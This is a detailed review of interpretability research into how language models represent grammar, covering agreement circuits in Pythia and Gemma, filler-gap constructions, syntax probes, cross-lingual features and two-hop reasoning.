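Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes (features, plus terms for what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct) explained most of the model's preference. With the same method, it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it, though Arora and colleagues later found much smaller neuron circuits. The description of the two routes has weaker support. Marks and colleagues kept only 86 nodes so that the diagram would be small enough to label, and these account for about a fifth of what the model does with these sentences (a faithfulness of 0.21).

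The same small model, Pythia-70M, represents singular and plural differently. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed "plural" features from plural subjects, and the model switched to singular verbs. Adding those features to singular subjects made it switch to plural verbs. Features for "singular" had less influence. The model seems to mark nouns as plural and treat unmarked nouns as singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov report similar results in two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that Pythia-70M puts more plural features on a noun than it uses to choose the verb.

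Finlayson and colleagues had suggested that plural verbs are GPT-2's default, because it preferred the correct verb form more strongly after plural subjects in every kind of sentence. The two ideas are compatible because English usually adds "-s" to plural nouns and singular verbs, as in "the keys open" and "the key opens", so the default can differ between nouns and verbs.

### One number signal for English and Spanish

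In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) identified an attention head in Gemma 2B, an open Google model, that carries the subject's number (singular or plural). They patched activations between sentences that differed only in the subject's number. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head at the final position. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separate clearly along one direction in the residual stream.

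One neuron in the MLP of the same layer reads this direction. Gemma's neurons can take large negative values as well as positive ones. This neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is" and "has" when its value is negative.

The same head and neuron matter most in Spanish. To test whether both languages use the same signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish ones. The model then predicted plural verbs instead of singular ones, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction weakened the preference for the right Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but fully reversed it only with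 plural ones.

A broader comparison suggests that sharing depends on whether a language requires agreement. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, covered 29 languages and five model families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They patched each attention head separately, mapped which heads mattered in each language, and correlated the maps within each model. The maps were similar among languages whose verbs change with the subject, and less similar between those languages and ones such as Chinese, whose verbs do not change. English was in between, and came closer to the first group in exactly the cases where its verb changes, as in "he speaks".

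Gidi and colleagues used prompts that asked for the conjugation of a named verb and ended with a pronoun, rather than ordinary sentences, so the models may have drawn on knowledge of conjugation tables. The prompts also had no attractors. The study is good evidence that the models use the same components to choose verb endings in different languages, but it doesn't test whether they also find the subject in the same way across languages.

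### An 18-neuron circuit

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account of agreement so far in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Their main model is pythia-1b, which has 16 layers (numbered from 0), each with 8 attention heads and an MLP of 8,192 neurons. To find the circuit for agreement, they used sentence openings with a prepositional phrase, such as "The guard near the doctors", and compared the model's scores for the singular verbs "is", "was" and "has" with its scores for the plural verbs "are", "were" and "have".

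To find candidate neurons, Yao and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They calculated these with relevance patching, which makes the gradients less noisy by holding each nonlinear step fixed at its current value. *RelP* (2025) had tested this method on agreement circuits in Pythia-70M. Yao and colleagues then added a few neurons by hand and removed neurons that made little difference. This left 18 neurons and one attention head, which handle the last two parts of the task and part of the first.

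Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They pass on and strengthen the information that the noun is plural. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. One neuron in layer 5 averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. The other nine behave similarly, which fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding that singular is the default.

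Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) then carries the subject's number to the final position. It shares its label with the head in Gemma 2B only by coincidence. The head's output has 256 dimensions, but distributed alignment search found a single dimension that accounts for nearly all of its effect on the verb. Swapping this dimension alone shifted the verb about as much as swapping the whole head, while swapping the other 255 had almost no effect.

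The remaining eight neurons act at the final position, in layers 14 and 15. Three promote the right verb. For example, one is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", and another does the reverse after singular subjects. The other five reduce the model's preference for the right verb, and removing all of them increases that preference by about 25%. Yao and colleagues do not explain why the model has these five neurons. Gemma 2B also has a head that lowers the right verb's score.

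The first step, recognising that "keys" is plural, probably happens earlier. Removing the layer 0 MLP's contribution at the subject makes the model much worse at predicting the verb, while removing the layer 5 MLP's makes almost no difference. Yao and colleagues left layer 0 out of the circuit because damage there affects so much else. They suggest that layer 0 creates the number signal, which their circuit then transports.

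### Calculating necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues measure the model's preference with what they call the agreement gap. For "The keys to the cabinet", it is

G = average of log(P(are) / P(is))

taken over 192 pairs of sentences, with the right verb for each sentence on top. In pythia-1b, G is +3.48, which means that the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. If the subject changes to "key" while "are" stays on top of the fraction, the gap becomes −3.48.

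To test necessity, they replaced the activations of all 18 neurons and the head with their averages. The gap fell to +0.76:

Necessity = (G − G(circuit averaged)) / G = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

To test sufficiency, they kept the sentence about "keys" but gave the circuit the activations it has for "key". The gap moved to −2.29, so the model now typically made "is" about ten times as likely as "are":

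Sufficiency = (G − G(circuit swapped)) / (G − G(other sentence)) = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

A score of 100% would mean that swapping the circuit has the same effect as changing the noun. Swapping L13 H7 and every MLP neuron along this route scores 88%. That swap involves about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit contains, so the small circuit captures nearly everything the route contributes. Yao and colleagues also left the circuit unchanged and gave the other neurons on the route activations from randomly chosen sentences. The gap stayed between +3.5 and +3.7, whether those sentences had singular or plural subjects.

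The sufficiency test is demanding because the circuit has to override information about the original noun's number elsewhere in the model. But the rest of the model keeps running normally, so the test doesn't show that 18 neurons and a head could produce agreement on their own.

### Where the circuit works and where it fails

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tested it on other sentences. They also took 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a version of each with the opposite grammatical number.

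| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The results also hold for words that Yao and colleagues didn't use to find the circuit. Sufficiency was 82% with 13 new nouns as subjects and 85% with 36 new pairs of verb forms, such as "runs" and "run".

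In most of these sentences, the subject is the first noun, so a model could succeed by matching the verb to the first noun. Yao and colleagues also tried openings with another noun before the subject, such as "At the office, the guard near the doctors". The model still strongly preferred the right verb, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%.

The circuit fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency drops to 42%, and swapping the circuit no longer reverses the preference. The full model still handles these sentences well, with a gap of +3.70, so it must use components outside the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the final position may work only directly after a noun phrase. Finlayson and colleagues had found that adverbs strengthen GPT-2's preference for the right verb, perhaps because they signal that a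 verb is coming. A second set of neurons that responds to adverbs would fit both results, but nobody has identified one in pythia-1b.

Activations from the simplest sentences also transfer poorly. When Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from sentences like "The guard" and inserted them into other sentence types, sufficiency was only 53 to 59%, compared with 85 to 93% in the opposite direction. This supports Finlayson and colleagues' view that models process adjacent and separated subjects somewhat differently, but the substantial overlap is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms.

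Some of the number signal also travels outside the circuit. A head in layer 15 carries a weaker version, and neurons at the preposition contribute too. By the end of training, L13 H7 reads number from the preposition about half as strongly as from the subject, so "to" in "The keys to the cabinet" carries some information about "keys". Marks and colleagues' second route in Pythia-70M also passes number through words between the subject and the verb. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that "that" and the verb after it receive information from the subject in the middle layers. Models of different sizes and families therefore seem to copy the subject's number to later words.

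### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia includes copies of each model saved throughout training, so researchers can see when a circuit appears. Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, each trained from a different random starting point. They counted a model as correct on a pair of sentences only if it preferred the right verb in both.

At step 512 of 143,000, the models favored singular verbs whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, within the first 2% of training, pythia-1b was correct on 99.0% of pairs. It finished at 94.8%, and its remaining errors were in sentences where the attractor and the subject differ in number. The pythia-410m models showed the same pattern, with a median of 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end.

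The circuit kept changing after this point, although performance changed little. Yao and colleagues counted how many neurons at the subject they needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In pythia-1b, the number fell from about 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then rose slightly to 31 by the end of training. Most neurons in the later, smaller sets were also in the earlier, larger ones, so training mostly narrowed the circuit to neurons it already included.

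The most important attention head also changed during training. At step 2,000, it was a head in layer 15 with a score of 49% (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency). L13 H7 had overtaken it by step 18,000 and reached 67% by the end, while the layer 15 head fell to 4%. Many of the same neurons stayed involved but began to work through L13 H7.

The ten pythia-410m models show how much of this is general. In eight of them, the number of neurons in the circuit fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end of training. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, after which their circuits grew again. One of these circuits later shrank a second time. The other model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, relearned it, and finished with about 255 neurons in its circuit. The leading head changed in six of the ten models, with no consistent shift towards earlier or later layers.

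Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for the smaller one, but they have not tested this. They compare the process to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and later switches to a more general solution. For facts, Hakimi and colleagues found instead that the number of active attention heads in OLMo-7B grew during training, though they measured whole heads rather than the smallest sufficient set of neurons.

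An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), followed four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models of different sizes. The models learned any given task after training on similar amounts of text, and larger models generally had larger circuits. The study also found that the overall procedure can stay the same when different heads take over its steps. The detailed evidence for this comes from another task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the same is true of agreement.

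### Does every model have one decisive circuit?

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) got different results from two sizes of GPT-2. They search one attention or MLP block at a time for a subset of weights whose output separates singular from plural subjects. They then remove those weights and check whether the model still gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. As a control, they remove the same number of weights at random.

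Lepori and colleagues found a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 in GPT-2 Small. Removing it greatly reduced performance, even on sentences with two attractors, which they had not used in the search. Removing random weights did no harm. In GPT-2 Medium, no single circuit had a large effect, though removing weights in layer 7 or layer 18 slightly reduced performance. The researchers suggest that several blocks may do the same job.

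Only part of the process has this redundancy. In both models, Lepori and colleagues found weights in the earliest MLPs that extract whether each noun is singular or plural, and removing these weights reduced agreement almost to chance. Yao and colleagues' results for layer 0 in pythia-1b suggest the same. GPT-2 Medium seems to identify a noun's number in one place but carry it to the verb by several routes.

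The methods also differ in ways that could make a circuit look more or less decisive. Lepori and colleagues counted how often the right verb remained more likely than the wrong one, while Yao and colleagues measured how much more likely it was. When Yao and colleagues removed their circuit from pythia-1b, 78% of that gap disappeared, but the right verb was still typically about twice as likely as the wrong one, so a count of right and wrong answers could miss much of the change. A search confined to one block also cannot find a circuit that spans many layers, as the one in pythia-1b does.

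Even within GPT-2 Small, studies disagree about which components matter. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) compared prompts with subjects such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob", and found the most influential head in layer 11 rather than layer 6. A circuit of 12 heads nearly matched the full model on the simplest prompts, but the most complex prompts required 125 of the model's 144 heads. For plural subjects, a 23-head circuit reached 53% accuracy, against 88% for the full model. These results are only weak evidence that agreement is spread across many heads, because the search added one head at a time and so can miss heads that only help in combination. Africa is also sceptical about the cases where the circuit did poorly. In addition, recognising "Alice and Bob" as plural takes more than detecting a plural noun.

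Circuit sizes from different studies are not directly comparable either. The 18 neurons in pythia-1b cover most of one route, while the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B reproduce nearly all of the model's preference, so the difference in size doesn't show that the larger model spreads agreement across more neurons.

Chance in training may matter as much as method. Pythia-410m has the same number of layers and attention heads as GPT-2 Medium. Across its ten versions, the leading head's final score ranged from 32% to 88%, so some versions depend mainly on one head while others rely on more heads. GPT-2 Medium may be one of the models that ended up with several routes.

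## How do models represent grammar beyond agreement?

Subject-verb agreement depends on one property of one noun, but much of grammar concerns relations between words, such as which noun a phrase describes, what a question word stands for, or who did something to whom. Linguists often draw these relations as a tree in which each link joins two words. In "The guard near the doctors sleeps", one link joins "guard" to "sleeps" and another joins "doctors" to "guard". The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Doctors" is therefore two links from "sleeps", even though the words are adjacent, and "guard" is only one link away with three words in between.

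### Reading the tree from the vectors

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, which tests whether a model's vectors contain this tree. For a given layer, the probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of words i and j, and dᵢⱼ is their tree distance. If the probe works, multiplying by B puts "guard" close to "sleeps" and "doctors" farther away. On a new sentence, researchers measure this distance for every pair of words and join the words into the tree with the shortest total length. The score is the share of correct links that this tree recovers. The example sentence has five links, so a tree with four of them right scores 80%.

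In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained this probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using about 40,000 parsed sentences. Scores typically peaked around the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. The researchers had subtracted each word's initial vector, so the scores mainly reflect what a model adds from context.

### Does syntax come before meaning?

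Older language software often worked as a pipeline that labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then analysed its meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued that BERT follows a similar order, representing syntax in lower layers than meaning.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers, 140 of them mechanistic. Among the 56 probing studies that report where syntax is best represented, the middle layers are the most common location. These studies usually describe syntax as weaker in other layers, not absent. Graichen and colleagues therefore favour a picture of gradual, overlapping changes across layers rather than a strict pipeline.

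The review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Only 19% of studies use interventional methods, 69% of the papers cover English alone, and 30% of the results come from BERT (58% including its close variants). BERT uses the words on both sides of each position, so models that read from left to right may process language in a different order.

These papers are good evidence that transformers contain a lot of information about syntax. Of 147 probing studies, 85% found such information, though publication bias may have raised that figure. The papers provide much less evidence about how models use it. In behavioural tests, models handle agreement better than constructions that depend more on meaning, such as negation, but the probing results show no substantial difference between the two.

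In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. For each layer, they measured whether neighbouring sentences in one set had neighbouring partners in the other, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same nearest neighbours).

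Sentences with matching structure had similarity scores above 0.7 in every layer. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, then high from the central layers until the last one. This supports part of the pipeline claim, since meaning emerges later, but syntax does not fade when meaning appears.

To separate the two, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same structure, so that their different meanings largely cancelled out. For meaning, they averaged translations of the sentence into six languages. They then removed one average, S, from a sentence's vector X:

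X′ = X − (X·S / |S|²) S

This leaves no component of X in the direction of S. They tested the result in two ways, by training a linear classifier to identify the sequence of parts of speech, and by checking whether a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches. These are the scores at the best layer:

| Average removed | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
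| Syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |

Removing syntax mostly harmed the syntax test, and removing meaning mostly harmed the meaning test, so the model stores at least part of syntax and part of meaning in separate directions. The evidence is mixed on whether meaning depends on syntax. On the neighbour measure, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar, while removing meaning hardly changed the similarity of sentences with matching structure. In the table, however, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find.

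Two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave broadly similar results, although in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped. The study used sentences of at most ten words and looked at the order of their parts of speech, which is a fairly shallow kind of syntax. A model can guess most parts of speech from the words themselves, so the high scores in early layers do not show that DeepSeek-V3 has parsed the sentence by then. Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene while the model was writing, so they did not test whether the model uses these directions to produce grammatical text.

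### Do clearer trees mean better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that structural probes recover, models with clearer trees should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, "Many girls insulted herself".

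Across the 32 models, structural probe scores explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Scores from a second probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, explained none of the variation. Models whose syntax trees were easier to recover did slightly worse on subject-verb agreement, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

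The only significant link was with pronouns such as "themselves". Agarwal and colleagues distrust it because they also found a link between accuracy on irregular word forms and the scores of a control probe that has nothing to do with sentence structure. They trained this probe to predict how similar two words are, regardless of the sentence. With many comparisons, some such links will appear by chance.

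A sample of 32 models could miss a modest relationship, particularly when the models differ in design, but comparisons within each model also found little sign of one. The researchers checked whether the probe found the most important link, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult sets of sentences. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only about 40 to 60% of the time. Only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs the model got right.

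A model may still use some of this structure. It could represent the link a particular construction needs in a form the probe does not detect, or get many pairs right without using a full tree. But the results mean that a high probe score does not measure how well a model handles grammar.

### Tracing grammar through a sentence

Interventions can test more directly what a model uses. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, assembled 29 grammar tasks and tested them on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of minimal pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but need different next words. They used a one-dimensional form of distributed alignment search, which looks for a single direction a in the residual stream and changes only that direction:

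b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here b is the vector from the sentence the model is processing, and s is the vector from its partner. The team measured the effect with a log odds ratio, which is 0 if the intervention changes nothing. If a model favours "is" over "are" by 20 to 1 and the intervention reverses this to 20 to 1 for "are", the odds change by a factor of 400 and the log odds ratio is about 6.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, pythia-1b, distributed alignment search had an average effect of 10.74, compared with 3.66 for directions from ordinary linear probes and 0.03 for random directions. In a control task, the search had to make the model output arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give" instead of the grammatical options. Subtracting the control results left 3.34 for distributed alignment search and 4.24 for probes, so the search no longer had an advantage. The search also found effects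 in an untrained model, so a large effect alone is weak evidence.

This result supports probing more than the BLiMP comparison does. A direction that a probe uses to detect one grammatical property can be used to change the model's behaviour, even though how well a probe recovers a whole tree does not predict accuracy.

Arora and colleagues studied in detail how pythia-1b processes two constructions. One involves "any", which usually needs a negative context. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but if "The" replaces "No", the model should prefer "some". Information about the negation moves to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers, and in the later layers to "landed", where the model predicts the next word. In the standard account of factual recall, by contrast, attention carries information about the subject directly to the final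 token.

The other construction has a question word that stands for something missing later in the sentence. In "what did she buy", "what" is the object of "buy", even though it comes first. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. The task used a harder case, "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", where the sentence should end after "of". If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs another word after "of", such as "him". Here, too, the information passes through several words before it reaches the end.

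For both routes, the model first learned to move information directly from the critical word to the end, then added stops in between as training continued. For "any", the main route was in place by step 3,000 of 143,000. For the filler, the main verb joined the route only after step 10,000. Yao and colleagues found that the agreement circuit in the same model also kept changing after performance had levelled off.

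### Do different fillers share a mechanism?

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) compared seven of the many English constructions that have fillers and gaps in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. For each construction, they paired an opening that has a filler with one that doesn't.

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
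| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked |
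| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked |

The openings without a filler still need an object, such as "him". In the others, the filler is already the object, so a full stop, a question mark or a word such as "was" should follow.

Boguraev and colleagues used the same one-dimensional search on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They learned a direction from six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh. If the model handled every construction separately, this direction should have had little effect on the seventh.

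They also tested the direction on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but has no gap. The other used verbs such as "ran" and "liked", where the choice is again between a full stop and "him" but there is no filler. In sentences with one clause, transfer to the held-out filler-gap constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control, at every position in the sentence. The three model sizes gave similar results. Because the direction had to work on a construction left out of the search, it is less of a concern here than in CausalGym that the search can force arbitrary outputs.

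But the sharing is only partial. A direction learned from fillers that refer to people ("who") worked less well on fillers that refer to things ("what"), even within one construction. Most accounts of English grammar treat the two the same way. Sharing also varied by construction. When the researchers learned a direction from one construction at a time, it tended to work better on the rarer of the other constructions. Their explanation is that common constructions appear often enough for a model to develop good mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for similar but rarer ones.

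The exceptions partly fit this explanation. Topicalisation is rare but received little from the others, perhaps because it shares few features with the frequent constructions. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven but gave little to the others, and they too are unusual in several ways. With only seven constructions, though, it is easy to find a reason for each exception after the fact. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these constructions, also interprets the findings as a shared representation to which constructions contribute unequally.

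Transfer from one-clause to two-clause sentences was weaker. It was strong up to the first noun after the filler, but nothing up to that point distinguishes the two types of sentence. It dropped at the first verb, which introduces the second clause, and returned by the final verb, next to the gap. The model may use the same mechanism near the filler and near the gap, but a different one to track the filler in between.

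### Grammatical concepts across languages

Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that Gemma 2B uses the same number signal for agreement in English and Spanish. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for similar overlap across 23 languages for concepts including number, gender and tense. They compared Llama 3 8B, trained mostly on English text, with Aya 23 8B, designed to cover all 23 languages.

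For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the middle layer. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced the probe's answer, and measured how many of these features different languages shared. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, which for two languages means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Overlap was about as high in Llama 3 as in Aya, so a model does not seem to need balanced training data to develop shared concepts.

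Brinkmann and colleagues tested how much the probes depended on the shared features by removing them. In Llama 3, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average performance to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so the probes depended mostly on that small set.

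That experiment shows only what the probes depend on. To test what the model depends on, the researchers also changed single features while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Activating one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other concepts. For some concepts, though, a single feature was often not enough. The researchers had to set features to values far above normal, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

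The features plausibly represent concepts that several languages share, but they are not a shared grammar. A model can use the same "plural" feature in both German and Turkish, even if it needs different mechanisms to decide which words should be plural in each.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" have different subjects, but in both the dog does the chasing. Linguists call the dog the agent and the cat the patient. These semantic roles involve both grammar and meaning, because a model has to use the form of the sentence to work out who did what to whom.

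In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) used minimal pairs to look for circuits that handle semantic roles. They scored the connections between components by their estimated influence on the answer and followed the results through training. Between 89 and 92% of the total estimated influence lay within 28 components. This suggests a compact circuit, but it does not mean that the 28 components alone would reproduce about 90% of the model's performance.

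The role circuits developed through gradual refinement, whereas the mechanisms for "any" and for fillers in pythia-1b appeared in distinct stages. The studies used different tasks and methods, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between roles and other grammar. Models of different sizes shared only 24 to 51% of their components, so a circuit found in a small model may not match the one in a larger model.

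*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. Training on text raised their F1 scores for identifying semantic roles by 12 to 19 points (on a 100-point scale) over untrained models of the same design. Some neurons responded mainly to agents. They were causally important in the smaller models but interfered with other roles in the larger ones. This trend may not continue in models the size of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

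### General rules or separate mechanisms?

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a view, made influential by Noam Chomsky, that speakers unconsciously apply rules to the hierarchical structure of sentences. A general rule for fillers and gaps would treat "who" and "what" alike and work in sentences with one clause or two. The Pythia models only partly meet this standard. They reuse something across all seven constructions, but how well it transfers depends on the type of filler, the construction and the number of clauses.

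The agreement circuit in pythia-1b is similar in this respect. It also works in relative clauses, which were not used to find it, but it works much less well when an adverb comes before the verb.

Models that do well on one kind of grammar in BLiMP tend to do well on the others, which seems to suggest a more general ability. However, Graichen and colleagues also found that larger models and models with more training data generally score higher. Increasing size and training data could improve many separate mechanisms at once, so this pattern cannot show whether models rely on a general ability or on separate mechanisms.

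Imperfect transfer does not show that a model lacks rules either. Boguraev and colleagues point out that nearly all theories of syntax allow many exceptions, and that people also make mistakes. How consistently a model must behave to count as following a rule is partly a matter of definition.

More specifically, a model might have a separate mechanism for detecting each construction, all of which write to one shared signal meaning roughly "an object is missing". This would explain why a direction learned from questions also works on clefts, but imperfectly. Distributed alignment search can find such a signal, but it does not identify the neurons and attention heads that write and read it. To tell a single mechanism from several that share a signal, researchers would need to map the circuits for several filler-gap constructions in the same model, in as much detail as Yao and colleagues did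 for agreement.

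## Does a model work out the middle step of a two-step question?

A person completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" would probably think of Texas first and then Austin. A language model can write out the same steps, but if it has to answer at once, it must either work out Texas internally or get to Austin some other way. For instance, it might associate Dallas with Austin because the two often appear in the same texts.

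Questions like this chain two facts together:

Dallas → (state) → Texas → (capital) → Austin

Each fact is called a hop, and Texas, the unstated middle answer, is the bridge entity. Answering a two-step question is one of the simplest forms of procedural knowledge, since the model has to use the result of one lookup as the input to another. In the staged account, earlier layers identify the bridge entity and later layers use it to retrieve the answer. The rival explanation is that the model associates the first entity directly with the last, without using Texas.

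### Swapping Texas for another state

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They drew an attribution graph and grouped related features under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

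To test these steps, the researchers intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Claude give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states also changed the answer, but only when the researchers activated their features more strongly.

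The swap shows that Claude uses its representation of Texas to choose the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. The Texas case does not show how often Claude reasons this way, because they chose their examples from successful cases and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A later Anthropic experiment, which removed readable concepts from Claude, suggests that newer versions also depend on such intermediate steps.

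### Two lookups at different depths

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 prompts to look for the two stages. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes to look for each entity in the vectors at "Imagine", where the first hop ends, and at the final "is".

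For prompts that the models completed correctly, the bridge entity was found at the end of the first hop in 46 to 75% of cases, and the answer was found at the final token in 71 to 86%. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared.

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge entity, end of first hop | Answer, final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
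| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

In between, information moves from "Imagine" to "is". To test for this transfer, Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the bridge entity appeared at the final token. At least one test detected the transfer in 78 to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

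The first hop resembles the enrichment stage of single-fact recall in position and depth. In the second hop, however, MLPs at the final token promoted the predicted word more often than attention did in all six models, whereas Geva and colleagues found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL. This difference makes sense if the model has to do a second lookup at the final token instead of just extracting an attribute from the subject, but it may partly reflect the different models used in the two studies.

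### When the bridge entity comes too late

Early work found that models often failed to combine facts they could recall separately. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that two older models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, got 56% and 41% of two-hop questions wrong even when they knew the individual facts.

The order of the layers could explain some of these failures. Suppose a model can retrieve John Lennon's spouse only in layers 8 to 12, but doesn't identify John Lennon until layer 20. By then, layers 8 to 12 have already run, and the model cannot run them again before it answers.

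Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the vector at one position in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the saved vector into the same position at an earlier layer, such as layer 8.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the layers in between process the information a second time.

The researchers applied back-patching to prompts that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves. For 32 to 66% of these prompts, depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer with at least one pair of layers. In LLaMA 3 8B, the figure was 39% at the end of the first hop and 47% at the final token.

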